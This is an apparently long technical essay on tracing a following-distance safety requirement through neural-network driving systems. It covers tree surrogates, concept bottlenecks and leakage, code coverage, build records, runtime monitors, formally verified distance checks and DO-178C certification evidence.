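| Gap too short | 360 | 360 | 0% |
| All | 36,000 | 360 | 99% |

Farooq and Iqbal checked where the tree and the network disagreed. Only 7% of the disagreements were in states with another drone very close by, which they give as a reason why the safety results carry over so well. But this figure means little without knowing what share of all states have a drone that close. If that share were 1%, the tree and the network would disagree in about 15% of those states, seven times the average rate.

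An assessor should therefore ask for the fidelity in situations that meet the requirement's precondition, here an estimated gap below d_min + 9 m. The bound also holds for these situations if both rates are measured on them alone. VIPER's weights serve the same purpose during training. Bastani and colleagues justify the weights with a task in which one policy differs from the best one in a single step and gets no reward, while another differs in almost every step and gets nearly the maximum reward.

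Even perfect agreement in tests doesn't show that the two models work alike. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin (2018) replies in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS may use only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race. The invented network that brakes only for brake lights would cause the same mistake if brake lights weren't among the tree's inputs. The tree would probably split on the gap instead, and PLAN-1 would link to a rule that the network doesn't contain.

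If the original is a finite table, a decision tree can reproduce it exactly. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses trees to explain a shield, a filter that blocks a network's unsafe actions. In one simulated motorway scenario, the shield is a table with 3,553 entries. A tree of nine nodes sorts the situations by risk without error, and further trees averaging 33 nodes list the permitted actions. In a simpler example, braking is the only permitted action when an obstacle is less than 5 m away.

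A link to such a branch does connect the requirement to something that limits the car, but it doesn't explain how the network chooses among the permitted actions. The rule also still needs checking against the requirement. The motorway shield enforces a gap of 20 m at speeds of up to 29 m/s, but at 29 m/s DEC-1 requires about 98 m behind an equally fast car. The fidelity bound also works in the opposite direction, when a network imitates something readable, such as the table behind ACAS Xu or the algorithm replaced by a cruise-level network from the aerospace company Collins.

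### A network that passes through named concepts

Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, built a concept bottleneck for following distance. They collected 643 short descriptions of traffic scenes, some written by the language model GPT-3.5 and some taken from the NuScenes driving dataset. For each video frame, an image-and-text model scores how well every description fits. A second network reads the sequence of scores and predicts the gap to the vehicle ahead. The team compared this with networks that use ordinary image features, on mostly motorway driving recorded by comma and on city driving from NuScenes:

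| Model | Average gap error, comma | Average gap error, NuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary network | 0.28 m | 0.74 m |
| Three other ordinary networks | 3.79 to 7.95 m | 1.31 to 26.5 m |
| All 643 concepts | 0.97 m | 4.21 m |
| 100 concepts chosen at random | 0.22 m | 0.51 m |
| 48 concepts chosen at random | 1.15 m | 0.02 m |

Echterhoff and colleagues call the full bottleneck competitive. It is competitive with most of the ordinary networks, but its error is three to six times that of the best one. They also left out gaps above 70 m, so the results don't cover the 103 m gap that DEC-1 requires at 30 m/s.

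Crowdworkers judged the explanations on 50 short clips per dataset, each shown with its three highest-scoring concepts. By majority vote, at least one of the three was correct in 94% of the NuScenes clips and 90% of the comma clips. Requiring only one correct concept is lenient, and in the individual ratings all three were correct only 23% of the time for NuScenes and 19% for comma. The paper also reports that the top concept alone explains 76% of the NuScenes scenes, but this figure comes from counting words that the concept shares with a written description of the scene.

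None of these figures shows that the concepts determine the predicted gap. The second network also receives the car's past speed, steering angle and distance to the vehicle ahead, which bypass the concepts. An average error of 2 cm from 48 random scene descriptions is hard to believe unless the network relies heavily on the past distances. The ordinary networks received the same history and some still did badly, so the differences in the table may be due as much to how well each training run went as to the concepts. There would therefore be little evidence to support a trace link from PER-1 to "a car in the lane ahead in close proximity".

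*Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter design. Its network takes video of the road and of the driver's gaze, and scores 17 explanations such as "road is clear ahead on the left lane". A sparse linear layer, which adds up a few weighted scores, then predicts one of seven manoeuvres from these explanations alone. A reviewer can read the weights directly. But the explanation about nearing an intersection with a green light occurs only about 15 times in the 1,568 clips, so a requirement linked to it would rest on very few examples.

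### Concept leakage

A strict bottleneck can still carry hidden information, because a concept's score is usually a number with many possible values. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, because the team helps to predict "male". This is called concept leakage, and it doesn't make the network less accurate, so accuracy tests won't find it.

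Suppose the only concept is "vehicle close ahead", and the recorded drivers braked behind lorries but tailgated motorcycles. The network could learn to output 0.9 for a close lorry and 0.8 for a close motorcycle, and to brake only above 0.85. An assessor who reads "vehicle close ahead: 0.8" will assume that the car is about to brake. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines the amount of leakage as

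H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the correct output according to the labels, c the true concepts, ĉ the predicted scores and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. If half of the close vehicles are lorries, knowing that a vehicle is close leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the driver braked. The score removes it, so one bit leaks.

Rounding the scores to yes or no ("hard" concepts) closes this channel, since 0.8 and 0.9 both become "yes". Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, found almost no leakage in networks with hard concepts, but some of these networks became much less accurate:

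| Image dataset | Ordinary network | Soft concepts | Hard concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 73% | 70 to 74% | 72 to 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 89% | 80 to 83% | 52 to 70% |
| PartImageNet | 77% | 71 to 75% | 9 to 10% |

PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a model given the true concepts got only 12% right. The networks with soft concepts must therefore get most of their accuracy from information beyond the named concepts.

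For following distance, the remedy is to choose sufficient concepts, which are the gap and the two speeds. These have to stay numbers, so some leakage remains possible. A network could add 4 m to every gap behind a motorcycle and still satisfy PER-1, which allows errors of up to 5 m. This does no harm if only PLAN-1 uses the gap, because PLAN-1's 9 m margin already allows for such errors.

A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored close to zero because it predicted the answer from the image without using its concepts. The overwriting test for modular networks would detect this. *Prism* (2026) applied such a test to a program that plays the board game Go. It replaced the concept in each of 500 positions with five alternatives and counted how often the move changed.

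Concepts can also depend on the wrong part of the picture. Alshami and colleagues used heat maps to estimate which pixels each concept depended on. In Pascal-Part, where concepts are parts of objects, only about 5% of the heat fell on the correct part, although most of the networks identified at least 96% of the concepts correctly. The percentages vary with the method used to draw the maps, but all three methods gave low percentages for this dataset. A "vehicle ahead" concept might respond to the road around the vehicle and fail on a different road surface.

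### Replacing the network outright

Rudin argues that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because it could then replace that model. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, nobody can trust it in any particular case. Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, while three rules about age, sex and previous offences predict arrests about equally well. When many different models fit the data about equally well, Rudin expects at least one to be readable.

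Bastani and colleagues also intended their trees to replace the network, not just explain it. Their 31-node tree for a simplified Pong played perfectly in tests, but a proof tool showed that it could miss a ball starting near the edge of the screen. The original network handled that case, so anyone using the tree to explain the network would have wrongly concluded that the network had this fault. The tree was easy to repair for use as a replacement. The researchers added one question at the top and used the tool to prove that the new tree never loses, but nobody knows whether the same is true of the network.

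Rudin's argument is strong for planning, because gaps and speeds are the kind of structured, meaningful data for which she finds little difference between simple and complex models. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) trained trees directly, without a network to copy. In simulated driving tasks, the trees matched the comparison models or beat them by up to 33%, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the neural networks.

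Camera input is harder, as Rudin acknowledges, because a short rule about individual pixels makes no sense. For images, Rudin suggests prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with typical parts learned in training, such as a sparrow's head, and base their decisions on the similarities. Such networks have recognised birds almost as accurately as ordinary ones. Alshami and colleagues' results show that, at least for concept bottlenecks, success with birds doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

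In *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel, Bonarens and Köster applied prototypes to pedestrian detection and, following Aravantinos and Diehl, drew up a trace matrix. Their detector had a miss rate of 13.8%, compared with roughly 15% for a simplified ordinary detector and 11.0% for the full version. The matrix links six low-level requirements to learned prototypes, network layers and code. But all six link to the prototypes, and they concern how the network is built, for instance that its internal space "shall be explicitly structured". None of them specifies which pedestrians the network must find. Feifel and colleagues point out that the layers that turn pixels into features remain unreadable.

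Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. Applied to each component separately, this rule would require a readable planner and allow a network for perception. It would also allow an end-to-end network that drives better than any divided design. Rudin makes a weaker proposal that is useful in such cases. Companies that introduce an opaque model would also have to report how well readable methods perform. For openpilot, comma would have to publish distance tests of both the old lead policy and the network that replaced it.

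## Linking the requirement to code

Openpilot's following behaviour runs in the car as code, both in the old lead policy and in the network that replaced it. Trace links normally end at code, so an assessor will want to know which lines of code in a network-driven car trace to SYS-1. The candidates are the inference code, the training code, the record of how developers built the weights, and the conventional code around the network.

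### Full coverage from one test

Here is inference code for the two-neuron network from the first interval proof, which computes an acceleration from the gap and the speed:

```
W1 = [[1, -0.5], [-1, 1]]      # weights from training
W2 = [0.3, -0.1]

def infer(gap, speed):
    a = 0
    for i in range(2):
        s = W1[i][0] * gap + W1[i][1] * speed
        if s < 0:
            s = 0
        a = a + W2[i] * s
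    return a
```

The function multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero. With other weights, the same lines could estimate house prices.

Under ISO 26262, testers should measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki list the standard's three measures. Statement coverage counts the statements that ran, and branch coverage counts the decision outcomes that occurred. MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) also requires tests in which each condition changes a decision's outcome by itself.

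These measures are useful for `limit_accel`. If every test uses a long gap, the braking line never runs, and the coverage tool reports it. But for `infer`, a single test with a gap of 8 m and a speed of 25 m/s runs every line and takes the decision `s < 0` both ways, because the two sums are −4.5 and 17. The result is −1.7 m/s². If training had produced a last weight of +0.1 instead of −0.1, coverage would still be complete, but the car would accelerate at 1.7 m/s² with another car 8 m ahead. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer likewise warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can give 100% coverage of a network.

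Instead of line coverage, some researchers measure neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. In this example, adding a second test with a gap of 100 m and a speed of 20 m/s raises neuron coverage to 100%, but two tests are hardly enough to judge how a car follows the one ahead.

### Reproducing the trained network

A link to inference code can show that the code computes the same function as the network that developers trained and tested. That claim needs evidence because the car usually runs the network with different software than they used. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) warns that common deployment software may alter a network, for example by converting some of its numbers to a less precise format while the program runs.

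ED-324 is an aviation guideline under development, according to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It places a document called the machine learning model description between training and implementation. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains that this document defines every operation of the network and how the operations fit together, but omits training details such as the loss function. A programmer can write the inference code from the description alone, so it serves as the code's low-level requirements, and a reviewer can compare the two. But these requirements specify convolutions and additions, and the required following distance is as hard to find in them as in the weights.

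Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail:

| The description defines | What can still differ in the car |
|---|---|
| The mathematical formulas | The number format (an 8-bit integer can't exceed 127) |
| Also the number format | The order of additions |
| Also the order of all operations | How the processor rounds and stores intermediate results |
| Also the use of the processor | Nothing, down to the last bit |

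The order of additions can change the result because computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 0 when calculated from left to right, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart. Reordering it as 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1.

Copying the training software's arithmetic exactly is expensive, and the work applies to only one version of that software. Valot and colleagues propose an error budget instead. Suppose the trained network overestimates the gap by at most 4.8 m in the test images, and PER-1 draws the line at 5 m. For each image,

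error in the car ≤ error of the trained network + difference between the two programs

so the two programs may differ by up to 0.2 m. Engineers check this with a back-to-back test, in which they run both programs on the same images and compare the outputs. If the trained network had used up the full 5 m, the copy would have to be exact.

Budgets for averages need more care, and one of Valot and colleagues' formulas appears to be wrong. Suppose the estimates are alternately 4 m too long and 4 m too short, so that the average squared error is 16 m². If the code in the car makes each error 0.5 m worse, the average rises to 20.25 m². For a difference of up to ε, their formula reserves

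ε² + 2ε · |average signed error|

which is only 0.25 m² here, because the signed errors cancel out. With the average *absolute* error in its place, the formula gives 4.25 m², which is exactly the increase.

ISO 26262 already lists a back-to-back test between model and code. The trained network can serve as the model and the program in the car as the code, so Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 judgement that the test doesn't apply to machine learning now looks mistaken. The test is probably the best evidence available for this link, though it can't reveal a fault that both programs share, such as following at 80 m.

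### Code generators and the time limit

*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes ACETONE, a tool that generates inference code meant for certification in aircraft. ACETONE reads a model description and produces a block of C code for each layer, in a fixed order and with fixed memory, so a reviewer can match each block to a layer. The code's results differ from those of the training software only by numerical error.

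The new version divides the layers among several processor cores. As printed in the paper, the program for the second core copies its input into the memory for one branch of the network, then runs the convolution on the memory for the other branch, which has not been filled. This is probably a mistake in preparing the listing. But a single test would run every line of such a program and so give full coverage, while a back-to-back test would almost certainly fail.

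An older generator, described in *A C Code Generator for Fast Inference and Simple Deployment* (2020), writes the weights into the C code as constants. This puts the network's whole behaviour in one source file that tools for ordinary software can examine, although people still can't read the behaviour from it. *NeuroCodeBench* (2023) provides 607 safety properties with known answers for testing such tools on networks in plain C. A proof about the C code can account for the program's rounding, which many proofs about the model leave out.

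The time limit in the following-distance requirement can be traced to the inference code. To keep up with a camera that takes 20 images a second, the network must process each image within 50 milliseconds. This limit can be a low-level requirement linked to the response time in DEC-1, and engineers can check it by calculating an upper bound on the running time of ACETONE's code.

Aït-Aïssa and colleagues did this for an image network based on GoogleNet. The bound was 29.0 billion processor cycles on one core and 26.8 billion on four. The gain was small because two large layers that they didn't divide account for 83% of the time. They ran the code on a different processor, where the part of the network that benefits from several cores took 186 million cycles. At a billion cycles a second, that part alone would take 0.19 s, and the camera would deliver almost four more images in that time.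 This network would be too slow for PER-1 on such a processor, however good its estimates were.

The extra cores also require code that has no counterpart in the model description. With four cores, ACETONE adds 24 shared variables for passing data between cores. These variables would look like orphans unless developers link them to the decision to use several cores.

### A penalty for short gaps

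Training code doesn't go into the car, but it can contain the requirement in readable form. For an end-to-end network, developers could add a term to the loss function that penalises any output above −4 m/s² when SYS-2 requires braking:

```
# [SYS-2]
def short_gap_penalty(a, must_brake):
    if must_brake:
        return max(0, a + 4) ** 2
    return 0
```

A reviewer can compare this function with SYS-2, and testers can check that the penalty is 16 for a constant speed and 0 for braking at 4 m/s². Thorough testing is worthwhile because training would carry the effect of a wrong sign into the weights, where no reviewer could find it. Reviewers can also spot orphans in a loss function. If it contains a second term that penalises hard braking to keep passengers comfortable, they should ask which requirement that term belongs to, since it works against SYS-2.

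The effect on the network depends on the weight λ that developers give the penalty. In the earlier example, 90% of the drivers in recordings with a short gap kept a constant speed and 10% braked at 4 m/s². Training now pushes the output a towards the value that minimises

0.9 · a² + 0.1 · (a + 4)² + λ · max(0, a + 4)²

which is a = −4 + 3.6/(1 + λ):

| Weight of the penalty, λ | Commanded acceleration |
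|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 m/s² |
| 1 | −2.20 m/s² |
| 10 | −3.67 m/s² |
| 100 | −3.96 m/s² |

The network gets close to −4 m/s² but never reaches it, because the penalty falls to zero there while the tailgaters' recordings still favour weaker braking. Developers could instead penalise everything above −5 m/s², which gives −4.58 m/s² for λ = 10. The network then brakes hard enough in these recorded scenes, but the penalty acts only on scenes in the training data. A strong penalty can also make the car brake needlessly in scenes that look similar but have a sufficient gap.

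Salay and Czarnecki would require developers to analyse whether the loss function represents safety adequately, and to build partial specifications into the training as far as possible. A link from SYS-2 to the penalty is good evidence that the developers tried to build that requirement into the training. To find out whether the penalty worked, they can train one network with it and one without, then run the same distance tests on both.

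### The build record

An assessor also needs to know which data, code and settings produced the weights in the car. Aravantinos and Diehl note how easily developers lose track of which version of a dataset they used to train a network. A build record prevents this by identifying each file by its hash, a short string that a program computes from the file's contents and that changes if anyone alters a single bit. A record with invented values could look like this:

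```
network:      follow-net 14
weights:      hash 9c41e7
dataset:      hash 50b21a
training code, architecture and settings:  hash 7f3d08
random seed:  17
software:     versions of training library, driver and compiler
hardware:     type and number of graphics processors
predecessor:  follow-net 13
```

If the weights in the car have the same hash as the file in the test report, that is strong evidence that the testers tested the right network, and the check is easy to do. The dataset's hash is weaker evidence, because it identifies a file but can't show that anyone trained the network on it.

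Repeating the training could confirm the dataset, but the new weights will often differ slightly even with the same seed. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run, which changes how the results are rounded. Each training step builds on the previous one, so these tiny differences can grow. Some training software has settings that enforce a fixed order, but they usually slow training, and a different graphics processor or library version can still change the result. A different hash after retraining therefore does not prove that the record is false. Engineers would have to compare the two networks' results in the distance tests, and a close match would make the record credible without proving it.

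According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects applicants to document the whole path from raw data to the deployed network. They must identify the training environment, but they have to qualify it (show that it is reliable) only if their safety argument depends on it. EASA prefers them to rely mainly on evidence about the finished network, which seems sensible because training is so hard to repeat exactly.

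Aravantinos and Diehl also want links from the dataset to its sources, such as sensor calibration. A link like this could have helped an engineer find the lidar delay that made distance labels up to 3 m too long.

### Tracing trial and error

The record's last line comes from a proposal by Aravantinos and Diehl. Developers mostly find architectures and settings by trial and error, so often the only justification for a version is that it did better than the previous one. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore propose linking each version to its predecessor and to the predecessor's score on a fixed metric, so that a reviewer can check that each step was an improvement. If the metric changes during the project, developers must recheck the whole chain.

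Aravantinos and Diehl call for a single metric, which is risky for a car with many requirements. Consider these invented results:

| Version | Change | All test scenes passed | Short-gap scenes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | – | 91.0% | 88.0% |
| 13 | More recordings of roundabouts | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| 14 | Penalty for short gaps | 94.0% | 95.0% |

Version 13 is an improvement when measured on all scenes, but it keeps its distance less often. A link from SYS-1 needs the figures in the last column, so developers should record a separate score for each safety requirement.

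Some improvements are also due to luck. Suppose developers try 50 equally good versions on 1,000 scenes, and each version has a 90% chance of passing any scene, independently of the others. The best will score about 92% on average. In Aravantinos and Diehl's procedure, developers guard against this by holding back a separate test set and using it only once, after the last change.

They admit that a developer could cheat by delivering only the final version and claiming that it was the first attempt. Assessors could insist that every chain start with a simple network from an approved list, but the developer could then jump straight from that network to the final one. Limiting each step to one added layer would prevent the jump but would also rule out networks that improve only after several new layers. A supplier may also have an honest reason to leave out steps, because the full chain could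 reveal trade secrets to the carmaker.

One of the paper's reviewers called the idea an excellent combination of design and testing traceability, but another complained that the paper didn't propose or evaluate a concrete metric.

Experiment trackers such as MLflow have since made the bookkeeping much easier. They can automatically log the settings, code version and scores of each training run, including failed runs. Hiding attempts becomes much harder if a company allows training only through such a tool and developers can't delete entries. Developers still have to write down why they expected a change to help. For version 14, the explanation would be a link from the penalty to SYS-2.

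### A monitor in a few lines

All of this code either runs the network or helps to make it. A monitor can instead enforce the requirement while the car drives. With the rule from SYS-2, `limit_accel` becomes:

```
# [PLAN-1]
def limit_accel(request, gap, speed, lead_speed, short_for):
    if gap < d_min(speed, lead_speed) + 9:
        if short_for >= 1.0:
            return min(request, -4.0)
        return min(request, 2.0)
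    return request
```

The network supplies `request`, and `short_for` is how long, in seconds, the estimated gap has been too short. Coverage is meaningful again, because testers need at least three tests to reach all three return lines, and each line corresponds to a phrase in PLAN-1. The function fulfils PLAN-1 for every possible request, so this link remains valid when the network is retrained, and an assessor who accepts it for version 13 doesn't have to examine it again for version 14.

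The monitor overrules the network after the fact. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, build the limits into the network instead. One use they describe for their design, ConstraintNet, is a controller that follows the vehicle ahead. Conventional code first computes the lowest and highest permitted acceleration from the measured distance and speeds. The network's last layer then mixes the two:

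a = p · a_min + (1 − p) · a_max, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(z₂ − z₁))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the outputs of the previous layer. Whatever their values, p lies between 0 and 1, so a lies between the limits. If SYS-2 requires braking and the limits are −8 and −4 m/s², even a network with random weights brakes at 4 m/s² or more. Because the last layer is also present during training, the network learns to drive within the limits. A network with a separate monitor may continue to output accelerations outside the limits, which the monitor must then override.

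The trace link from SYS-2 then ends at the code that computes a_max. Brosowsky and colleagues set a_max to the highest acceleration from which the car can still brake in time, assuming that the vehicle ahead keeps its present acceleration. If both cars cruise at 30 m/s, a gap of 20 m can pass this check, whereas DEC-1 requires 103 m in case the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Engineers who use the design for SYS-2 would have to replace this calculation.

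The guarantee also has a gap. If another driver cuts in sharply, keeping the distance might require an acceleration of −7 m/s² when the lower limit is −5. The upper limit is then below the lower limit, and the formula returns a value between −7 and −5, which is too weak to keep the distance. Brosowsky and colleagues don't discuss this case or report any results for the controller, although they mention promising experiments.

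### A distance check with a machine-checked proof

A monitor's few lines can still contain a mistake in the mathematics. Rizaldi and colleagues rule this out for their distance check with Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a proof. They first define a collision, which is a moment at which the two cars' positions coincide while both brake as hard as they can. They then prove that the check returns "true" exactly when no collision will happen. In the notation used here, with braking as positive numbers, the check is:

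```
def safe(gap, v, b, v_lead, b_lead):
    if gap > v**2 / (2*b):
        return True
    if b > b_lead and v > v_lead and v/b < v_lead/b_lead:
        return gap > (v - v_lead)**2 / (2*(b - b_lead))
    return gap > v**2 / (2*b) - v_lead**2 / (2*b_lead)
```

The middle case is easy to overlook because the cars can collide while both are still moving, even if the gap exceeds the difference between their braking distances. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². Their braking distances are 56.25 m and 50 m, a difference of 6.25 m. With a gap of 10 m, the rear car still hits the front car after 1.4 seconds because it is faster at first. The check correctly requires a gap of more than 12.5 m.

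The formula in DEC-1 compares only where the cars stop. That is enough with its present values, which have the front car braking harder than the rear car. An engineer who fitted better brakes and also assumed a slow-braking lorry ahead could make the formula unsafe without realising it. DEC-1 should therefore state next to the values that the front car must brake harder than the rear car.

Isabelle also generated the program that Rizaldi and colleagues ran, so nobody had to translate the proved formulas into code by hand. The program checked 3.9 million records of traffic on a US motorway in under three minutes and found a safe distance in 99.74% of them. This is probably the strongest of the links from a traffic rule to code, since a reviewer mainly has to judge whether the definition of a collision and its assumptions are right. One assumption is a response time of zero. With the braking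 values from DEC-1, the program accepts any distance above 56 m at 30 m/s, so its proof doesn't cover the 103 m rule.

### Traffic rules as logic programs

*Driving, Fast or Slow?* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate traffic rules into short logic programs. One model writes the program, a compiler checks its form, and a second model judges whether it matches the rule. If the program fails either check, the first model tries again. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each translated all seven rules correctly on the first attempt. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, the process eventually accepted all seven programs, but only six were correct.

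The programs are easy to read. In this language, alternatives go on separate lines, so an attempt at SYS-1 for two speeds could look like this:

```
# [SYS-1] for speeds in km/h and distances in m
gap_ok if speed <= 54 and distance(vehicle) > 38.
gap_ok if speed <= 108 and distance(vehicle) > 103.
```

This is a rough version of SYS-1. The language provides the car's own speed but not the speed of the vehicle ahead, so these lines use the distances for cars travelling at the same speed. `distance(vehicle)` also doesn't distinguish lanes, so a car driving alongside would count as a violation. Kohaut and colleagues instruct the judging model to accept a reasonable approximation when the language can't express a rule exactly. That suits their goal of predicting where other road users will go, but a monitor needs a stricter judge.

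Neither check tests whether the rule makes sense. One of the seven rules requires vehicles to stay more than 5 m apart and forbids accelerating towards a vehicle less than 2 m away. The second part is redundant, because a vehicle that close has already broken the first, and a flawless translation would preserve this redundancy.

Kohaut and colleagues' system adjusts the probabilities of six predicted paths for another road user, so it also doesn't limit what the car does. Applying the rules in every scene made the predictions worse, so the system uses a small trained network to select when to apply them. That is reasonable for prediction, since real drivers break rules, but a monitor that a network can switch off can't guarantee a minimum distance. The translation step may be more useful for traceability, as a quick way to draft monitor code for an engineer to check.

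### A gap of 40 m that looks like 65 m

Every one of these monitors depends on a measured gap. Suppose a monitor enforces the two-second rule at 30 m/s, which requires 60 m, and brakes whenever the estimated gap is shorter:

| True gap | Estimated gap | Monitor | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 68 m | Lets the request through | Fulfilled |
| 55 m | 57 m | Brakes | Broken, but the car responds |
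| 40 m | 65 m | Lets the request through | Broken, and the car doesn't respond |

In the last row, the monitor works exactly as written. Its trace link is correct, its coverage is complete, and a proof of its code would still hold, yet the car is 20 m too close because the estimated gap is 25 m too long. PER-1 tolerates an error of only 5 m. Raising the threshold by 5 m wouldn't help, since the 65 m estimate would still not be below the new 65 m threshold. To catch this error, the monitor would have to brake at every estimated gap up to 65 m. To catch the same error at a true gap of 59 m, it would have to brake at every estimated gap up to 84 m.

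Rizaldi and colleagues make this dependence explicit. A second version of their check accepts a range for each measurement, and its guarantee holds only if the true values lie within those ranges. That condition is a perception requirement much like PER-1. The second version also can't always reach a conclusion. With a measurement uncertainty of 0.125, it confirmed a safe distance in only 90.92% of the motorway records, so a monitor that braked whenever it couldn't confirm one would brake often.

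A second measurement helps more than a larger margin. If the monitor uses the shorter of a camera estimate and a radar reading, the car can get too close unnoticed only when both are too long. If each is badly wrong in one situation in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in one in a million. But if half of the camera's failures happen in heavy spray that also makes the radar fail, both fail in one in 2,000. Whether failures are independent also matters when a monitor compares two networks, as in Dmitriev and colleagues' airport-sign system.

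An end-to-end network has no estimated gap to pass to the monitor, so the carmaker must add a component that measures the gap. PER-1 applies to that component. If the component is also a network, the link from SYS-1 goes through the readable monitor to another set of weights.

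## Judging whether the links are enough for certification

An assessor has to decide whether other evidence makes up for a link that ends at weights people can't interpret. The most detailed public example comes from aviation, where Dmitriev and colleagues checked their Runway Sign Classifier against each objective of DO-178C.

### 23 objectives

Dmitriev and colleagues describe three versions of the system. The first shows signs to the pilots and needs only level D. The second warns the crew or brakes automatically when the aircraft is about to pass a holding position (a place where it must wait for clearance), and it needs level C. The third, which they leave for future work, would support taxiing without a pilot and would need level A or B.

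For the level C version they examined 23 objectives that don't apply at level D. They count 14 as met directly. Four more concern the program that runs in the aircraft, and they covered these by testing the network model instead. They justify the remaining five by the system's architecture:

| Objective | What developers must show | What Dmitriev and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| A-2#5 | They have identified derived low-level requirements and passed them to the safety assessment | Practically infeasible, because nobody can trace what the network contains |
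| A-4#6 | Low-level requirements trace to high-level requirements | The same problem |
| A-7#4 | Tests cover the low-level requirements | No suitable measure for a network |
| A-7#7 | Tests run every statement of the code | The measure says little about a network |
| A-7#8 | Tests cover the data and control connections between parts of the software | Ordinary methods would work, but the study left this out |

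The last row doesn't fit the justification. Ordinary methods can meet its objective without relying on the architecture, but nobody applied them. An assessor should therefore count four objectives as justified by architecture and one as still open.

The two tracing objectives correspond to the two uses of trace links. A-4#6 requires a reason for each part of the design, and A-2#5 requires identifying the parts that don't come from a higher requirement. Suppose a programmer makes `limit_accel` ignore a measured gap of exactly 0 m because a dirty sensor reports 0. No higher requirement mentions this, so it is a derived requirement, and the safety engineers need to know about it because the car would keep driving without a measurement. A network can learn similar behavior in training, with no programmer to report it to them.

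For some of the 14 objectives counted as met, the evidence is also weaker than "met" suggests. Two of them concern conformity with design standards, and the evidence for these is a peer review of the network models. Reviewers can check a network's layers and documentation this way, but not its weights.

### Two networks and a monitor

The architecture that fills the gaps consists of two networks and a monitor. The networks differ in nearly everything the developers could vary:

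| | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Finds and classifies signs in one pass | Proposes regions, then classifies them |
| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the networks, and the requirements also call for different hardware and testers. The monitor checks whether the networks agree on the type of sign and the position of the box around it. If they do, it passes on YOLOv2's answer. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

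The reasoning is that if one network has learned something unwanted, the other probably hasn't, so they will disagree and the monitor will block the output. This is a sensible substitute for tracing, but tracing would show that the design has no unexplained parts, whereas the monitor is supposed to stop them from having an effect. Whether it does depends on how strict it is and how often both networks make the same mistake.

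The monitor isn't very strict about position. It measures agreement as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and it accepts any value of 0.32 or more. If one of two equal-sized boxes is shifted sideways by half its width, they share half a box and cover one and a half, which gives 0.33, so the monitor would accept them as the same sign.

Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. They derived it by fitting a distribution with a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54 to the overlaps they observed on test images. The mean and standard deviation can't both be right, because a quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.66 has a standard deviation of at most √(0.66 · 0.34) ≈ 0.47. An assessor should ask for the raw overlaps and recalculate the threshold.

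More importantly, a threshold chosen for availability is based on how often the networks agree, without considering how much disagreement is dangerous. This may do little harm for a sign warning, because the type of sign matters more than the exact box. It would be a serious mistake for two networks that estimate the gap to the car ahead. If they differ by more than 20 m in one image in 20, a tolerance of 20 m would give 95% availability and let through errors four times as large as PER-1 allows.

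### When both networks are wrong

A monitor that compares two networks can't detect a mistake that both make. Dmitriev and colleagues measured how well the boxes overlap, but not how often both networks were wrong about the same image, so their study doesn't show whether the networks fail independently.

There is a general reason to expect that they don't. Some images are harder than others. Let d be the probability that a network gets a particular image wrong. If both networks find the same images hard, and are otherwise independent, then

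P(both wrong) = (average of d)² + variance of d

Complete independence would leave only the first term. An invented example shows how large the second can be:

| Images | Share of all images | Each network wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 95% | 0.5% | 0.0025% |
| Fog | 5% | 30% | 9% |
| All | 100% | 2.0% | 0.45% |

If the two networks' errors were independent, we would expect an average error of 2% to make both wrong in 4 of 10,000 images. The actual number is 45. Using separate teams and programming languages doesn't help, because the fog hides the sign from both networks.

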